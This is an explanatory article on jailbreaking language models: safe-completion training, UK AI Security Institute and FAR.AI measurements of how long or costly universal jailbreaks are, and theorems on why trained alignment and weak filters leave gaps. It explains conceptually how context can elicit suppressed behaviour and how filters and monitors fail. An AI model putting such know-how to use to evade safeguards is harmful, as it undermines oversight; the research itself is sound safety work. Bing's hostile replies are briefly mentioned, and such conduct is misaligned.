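OpenAI's older safety training had a related weakness in that it depended heavily on how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

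Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without usable detail, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

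An answer can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers a good alternative. These invented scores for an ambiguous request illustrate the effect:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero, but greater helpfulness can outweigh a minor violation. For example, a fully helpful answer with a minor violation and a safety score of 0.8 would earn 0.80, more than the perfectly safe answer in the last row.

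OpenAI compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. An automated grader rated GPT-5's answers safe more often, by nine percentage points on ambiguous requests and ten on malicious ones. GPT-5's failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

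GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so safe completions may not explain the whole improvement. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the other on ambiguous requests and about as safe on malicious ones overall. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crime and other wrongdoing, but the researchers think those extra failures were mostly minor, the kind that the multiplied reward could permit.

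People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without being told OpenAI's safety policy:

| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

These ratings are valuable because the people who gave them were not applying the rules that OpenAI had used in training. They suggest that the method's clearest benefit is making answers more useful without making them less safe. In the controlled comparison, safety improved by only three points, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a match.

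OpenAI still uses the approach. It reports that, on difficult examples from real use, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. Astra also improved on conversations where no single message reveals harmful intent. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives, although its method preserves the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer.

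Safe completions have not stopped deliberate attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol came out almost a year after the method was introduced, and with its filters' blocking switched off, it kept nearly all its hacking ability under the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found. Judging the answer makes a model less sensitive to innocent differences in wording, but an attacker can still look for wording that makes the model misjudge its answer.

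### How long experts need to break a system

The UK AI Security Institute measures the combined strength of a company's safeguards by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that were both tested for biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

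The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The prohibited information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

A rise this large is hard to explain if companies were only fixing individual examples. If a system had 40 equally hard-to-find jailbreaks, removing one would increase the average search time by less than 3%, and making the search 40 times as long would require removing 39. Real jailbreaks are not equally hard to find, so closing a few famous ones can produce a large jump on its own. But the second system had no such easy jailbreaks left, and the institute credits the improvement to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks.

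The protection did not extend far beyond biology, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's red team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A monitor trained to detect one kind of misuse may not stop other kinds. The institute also found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.

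More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not. The institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

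The next published time for developing a jailbreak was no longer than the previous one, although it concerned a different danger. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the safeguards the company's strongest yet. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

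The times of six hours for cybersecurity and seven hours for biology are not enough to determine whether safeguards overall have become stronger or weaker. If cybersecurity was among the subjects that took about 10 minutes in the earlier test, six hours would be a big improvement, but the talk gave no breakdown of those subjects.

Expert time is also becoming a less complete measure of the effort needed to find a jailbreak, because much of the work is now automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using a program to send thousands of prompts to a system that had at first refused. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. Six hours of an expert's time may therefore involve far more attempts than two years earlier.

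FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking models in dollars. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions, looking for universal jailbreaks that would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

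This qualifies the institute's finding that every system fails, but does not contradict it. FAR.AI showed only that its own attacks failed up to a certain cost, and the institute may have used better ones. OpenAI had also worked to counter the jailbreaks that the institute found in GPT-5.6 before its launch, so the two groups may have attacked different versions of the safeguards.

Bringing weaker companies' defences up to the level of the strongest may be easier than making a strong system unbreakable. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. The companies behind Grok and Gemini could therefore make their models much harder to attack without waiting for new research.

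## Mathematical limits of training and filtering

The UK AI Security Institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. Two groups of theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that some weaknesses would remain even with excellent engineering, though the jailbreaks the Institute found could all come from engineering faults that more work would remove. One proof concerns safety training and the other concerns filters.

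### A model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a blend of two imaginary models. One behaves badly in some respect, such as being rude or racist, and the other behaves well. Before anyone has typed anything, the blend is:

P = a × P(bad) + (1 − a) × P(good)

P is the probability the real model gives a piece of text, and P(bad) and P(good) are the probabilities the imaginary models give the same text. The number a is the bad component's starting weight, which safety training makes small.

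A language model learns from many sources, some polite and some toxic. We can sort these sources into two groups and treat each group as one component, so Wolf and colleagues do not have to assume that the model contains two separate parts.

The weights change as text arrives. A reader does something similar with an unsigned letter that could be from either of two people. Every phrase typical of one of them makes that person more likely to be the author. For the model, the rule is:

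new odds of bad to good = old odds × P(bad) / P(good)

P(bad) and P(good) are the probabilities that the bad and good components would produce the text that has just arrived. If the bad component was twice as likely as the good one to produce it, the odds in favor of the bad component double.

Suppose a is one in a million and each piece of context doubles the odds:

| Pieces of context | Odds of bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
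|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |

After ten pieces, the bad component still has only a thousandth of the weight, so a tester who stopped there would see almost nothing wrong. After ten more pieces, the odds are about even.

Each additional piece of context multiplies the odds, so the context needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/a. If better training cut a from one in a million to one in a billion, the model would be a thousand times less likely to misbehave unprompted, but about ten more pieces of context would cancel the improvement.

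### The theorem on training

Wolf and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about the length of a prompt. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to 1 for very good. If the bad component's average score always stays below some negative level, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average to within ε of that level, or below it. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

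sentences = (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / k

k is the average evidence in each sentence, measured as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the sentence multiplies the odds. If each sentence doubles the odds, k is about 0.69. With that k, a at one in a million and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 25 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also examined common protections. Instructions to behave well, such as a system prompt, count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs extra text in proportion to their length to outweigh them. The instructions therefore help, but their protection is limited. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/k sentences to the text the user needs. If each sentence doubles the odds, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds about ten sentences.

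A conversation gives the model some protection because its own good replies become part of the context. A refusal in the first turn makes a refusal in the second more likely, so an attacker needs more text than in a single prompt. Bing's quarrels with users showed the opposite effect, in which bad replies made further bad replies more likely.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the bad component has some weight, however small. This condition is easy to accept for RLHF, because no finite difference in reward can bring the probability of a harmful answer to zero. But the theorem does not cover a training method that removes a behaviour completely.

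A more demanding assumption is that the components remain distinguishable, so that further bad text keeps adding evidence. If both components would continue a long, rude conversation in much the same way, more rudeness would barely change the odds between them. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required length could then follow a different rule.

The theorem also applies only to "frozen" models, whose weights and internal workings stay the same after training. It guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. One sentence is enough for an insult, but working instructions for a weapon require many correct sentences, and a component that produces harmful text may not be able to produce correct instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring longer passages instead, which would change the values of a and k.

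### Evidence from real models

Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a small model that Meta had trained with RLHF, to be disagreeable. They then gave the original model increasing amounts of text from the copy. Across their experiments, they estimated a, the weight of the bad component, at between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet about three sentences of the copy's text were enough to change the original's behaviour. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

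Three sentences is close to what the theory predicted, but the model was old and small, and the behaviour was fairly harmless. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much context a current model would need before it gave dangerous instructions.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the chat model with its base version, which had no safety training. For both disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, each sentence supplied about five times as much evidence in the trained model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so less context is needed to bring it out.

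Such training could make a model safer for ordinary users but more vulnerable to attackers. Suppose it cuts the starting odds of bad behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a million, but each bad sentence then multiplies the odds by 32 instead of two. Reaching even odds would then take four bad sentences instead of about ten. Wolf and colleagues left the conjecture open, and the evidence for it is thin, covering only two behaviours in one family of models.

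Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested the mixture idea more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024). They trained small models on artificial text from five sources whose true mixture they knew. They then fine-tuned the models to favour one source and measured how quickly examples from the others revived the suppressed patterns. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the weight the models initially gave each source and left their knowledge of each source intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before these weights shifted.

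The team also studied real models with one billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but had not made the model slower to pick it up from examples. This supports the main argument of Wolf and colleagues, though it doesn't confirm their conjecture that training makes the behaviour easier to bring out.

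Other formulas fit the data about as well. On the artificial text, Arora and colleagues' formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the next best formula. When they fitted the formulas to whole curves, the other formulas did slightly better. So models behave roughly as the mixture theory predicts, but they may work quite differently inside.

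### Changing the model while it runs

The limit applies only to frozen models, so it could be avoided by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Wolf and several colleagues explored this approach in a later paper. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes prompts and steering in the same terms. A prompt supplies evidence for or against a behaviour, while steering shifts the model's starting odds whatever the prompt contains.

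Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved that strong enough steering can guarantee good behaviour under certain conditions. The main one is that the model's internal activity must clearly separate good answers from bad ones. Their lower bound is:

behaviour score ≥ tanh(steering strength + arctanh(score without steering))

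In this formula, one unit of steering multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least 7.4. If a prompt has lowered a model's rate of good answers to 25%, one unit raises it to at least 71% and two units to 95%. A more effective attack would require stronger steering.

Steering also disturbs abilities unrelated to the behaviour. For small amounts of steering, good behaviour improves roughly in proportion to the strength, but the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength therefore roughly doubles the improvement and quadruples the loss. Gentle steering can be worthwhile, but guaranteeing good behaviour on every prompt could require steering so strong that the model became useless.

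*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves another conflict between safety and usefulness. It treats a model's behaviour as a very smooth function whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. Fixing the model's exact behaviour on harmful inputs therefore also fixes its behaviour on nearby harmless ones. If the company wants different behaviour on those harmless inputs, no single set of weights can meet both requirements exactly. The proof covers only exact requirements, so a model might still come close enough to both for practical use.

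### The theorem on filters

A company could accept that training is imperfect and rely on a filter to catch what gets through. To keep costs and delays low, companies usually make the filter much smaller than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference in computing power can create a gap in the defences. Their main theorem, in plain terms, is:

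*There are models for which no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, provided that time-lock puzzles exist.*

The filter must also let harmless prompts through. Intuitively, recognising the real request in a prompt may take more computation than the filter can use, while the model has enough time to do it.

A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic puzzle that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only through a long series of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist. The best-known design, from 1996, relies on the belief that a certain long calculation with very large numbers has no shortcut for anyone who lacks a secret key. A powerful quantum computer could break it, but cryptographers hope newer designs would resist one.

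Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. They also proved that a model and a malicious user that share a secret key can defeat much more powerful filters.

Output filters have more information than filters that read only the question, because they can read both the question and the answer. Ball and colleagues nevertheless proved that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient output filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This applies when the harm is hard to see in the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out filters for plainly worded bomb instructions.

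### How much weaker the filter must be

In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state how large the gap in computation between filter and model must be for the theorem to apply. If the model can take t steps in a row, the theorem covers filters limited to far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model could take a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million. A filter that does a tenth of the model's work might therefore fall outside the theorem.

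Ball and colleagues conclude in the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only filters far weaker than the model. The theorem also doesn't show that an equally powerful filter would be safe. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that such a filter isn't ruled out, but that attackers might fool it too.

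The gap in practice between a chat model and its filter may be wider than their sizes suggest. Many current models reason through a long series of steps before answering, while a small classifier may read the prompt only once.

Ball and colleagues use the theorem to criticise a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, who want to build an AI system that explains the world without pursuing goals and use it to guard more active systems. The theorem applies if the guard is much weaker than the system it watches. If the guard is just as capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system. One reason may be that people want a system that can act for them, which Bengio's guard would not do.

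### Existence and cost

The theorem on filters concerns models that somebody has altered. For any ordinary model, Ball and colleagues show how to build a version that behaves normally on ordinary prompts but fails on special ones. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that this does not make every released model "already jailbreakable". The title of Quanta Magazine's article on the result, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is stronger than the theorem supports.

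Ball and colleagues accept this limit and call the behaviour of their altered model "contrived". But they point out that attackers have exploited flaws that seemed contrived before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, by using a weakness that experts had considered mostly theoretical. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers inspired by the filter theorem got forbidden information from several commercial chatbots in October 2025. This shows that attackers can use the idea in practice, although it doesn't prove that every filter will fail.

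The theorem applies most directly when an organisation has to guard a model it did not build and cannot inspect. A regulator that can only send prompts to a company's model is in this position, and Ball and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to the weights. A company that guards its own model knows more about how it was made, so the theorem is more of a warning in that case.

The theorem on training leaves a smaller gap between proving that the prompts exist and finding them. Wolf and colleagues describe how to produce the prompts, and their method worked on Llama 2. The method requires a good substitute for the model's bad component, which is easier to make if the model's weights can be downloaded. Their formula gives only an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may exist.

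Neither theorem predicts how much work an attacker would need against a particular system, and the UK institute's search times show that the amount of work can change a great deal.

### Bans, monitoring and retraining

A company can also take action against users, which neither theorem covers. If an attacker's attempts succeed once in 1,000 tries and the company bans each account after ten failures, each account has about a 1% chance of success, so the attacker would need around 100 accounts on average. This assumes that the company notices the failures, and bans have no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model.

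Monitoring conversations after they end avoids the time constraint that makes input filters weak. A filter has to decide while the user is waiting, but a later review can use as much computation as the model did, or more. The review can be too late to prevent harm from a single answer, though it can reveal an attack in progress. It also can't catch outputs whose harm nobody can recognise from the text.

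Wolf and colleagues restrict their theorem to frozen models and accept that a company can avoid it by changing the model as it runs. Retraining between attacks helps less in theory. It may stop a particular jailbreak, but the new model is also frozen, so the theorem still applies if the bad component keeps any weight. They also accept that limiting prompt length could work in principle. Bing's cap on turns was such a limit, but if three sentences are enough for an attack, as they were for Llama 2, a company can hardly set the limit low enough and keep the chatbot useful.

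### Filters with access to the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's weights and internal workings. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the team had started by asking whether people could align language models "externally without understanding how they work inside", which the theorem implies is impossible.

The theorem on filters may therefore not apply to a probe of the kind Anthropic uses, because the probe reads the model's own activity. If the model spends a long time working out what a prompt means, the probe can use the result without repeating the work. Even so, the probe may fail, because it needs a recognisable sign of harm in that activity, and an attacker may be able to disguise the sign as well.

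The two theorems have different implications for design. Ball and colleagues want judgement built into the model because a weak outside filter can fail. Wolf and colleagues show that enough context can overcome judgement trained into a frozen model. Probes and steering fall between these approaches, since they use the model's internal activity but can still block or change its behaviour after training.

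### Later attempts to extend the limits

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argued that some harmful answers may always get through if training makes them rarer without removing them and the filter has limited computing power. They tested this on several models, increasing the number of possible answers the filter could compare. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero.

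The experiment is weak evidence for a permanent limit because Dutt and colleagues identified harmful answers mainly by searching for keywords. A refusal that names the dangerous subject can contain the same words as an answer that helps, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been refusals. Their filters also relied on simple signs such as keywords, length and confidence, so the results don't show what a good probe could do.

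In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to derive a limit on both safety training and the separate programs that companies run alongside their models. Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses separate results about the limits of computation to argue against expecting a general method for certifying that an AI system will behave well in every situation. It accepts that people may still verify systems with a narrower purpose. For example, if a chatbot can only choose from 500 approved answers, its developers can read all 500 before release. If nobody can verify a system in advance, a company can monitor it during use, but the paper cites the filter theorem as a limit on such monitoring.
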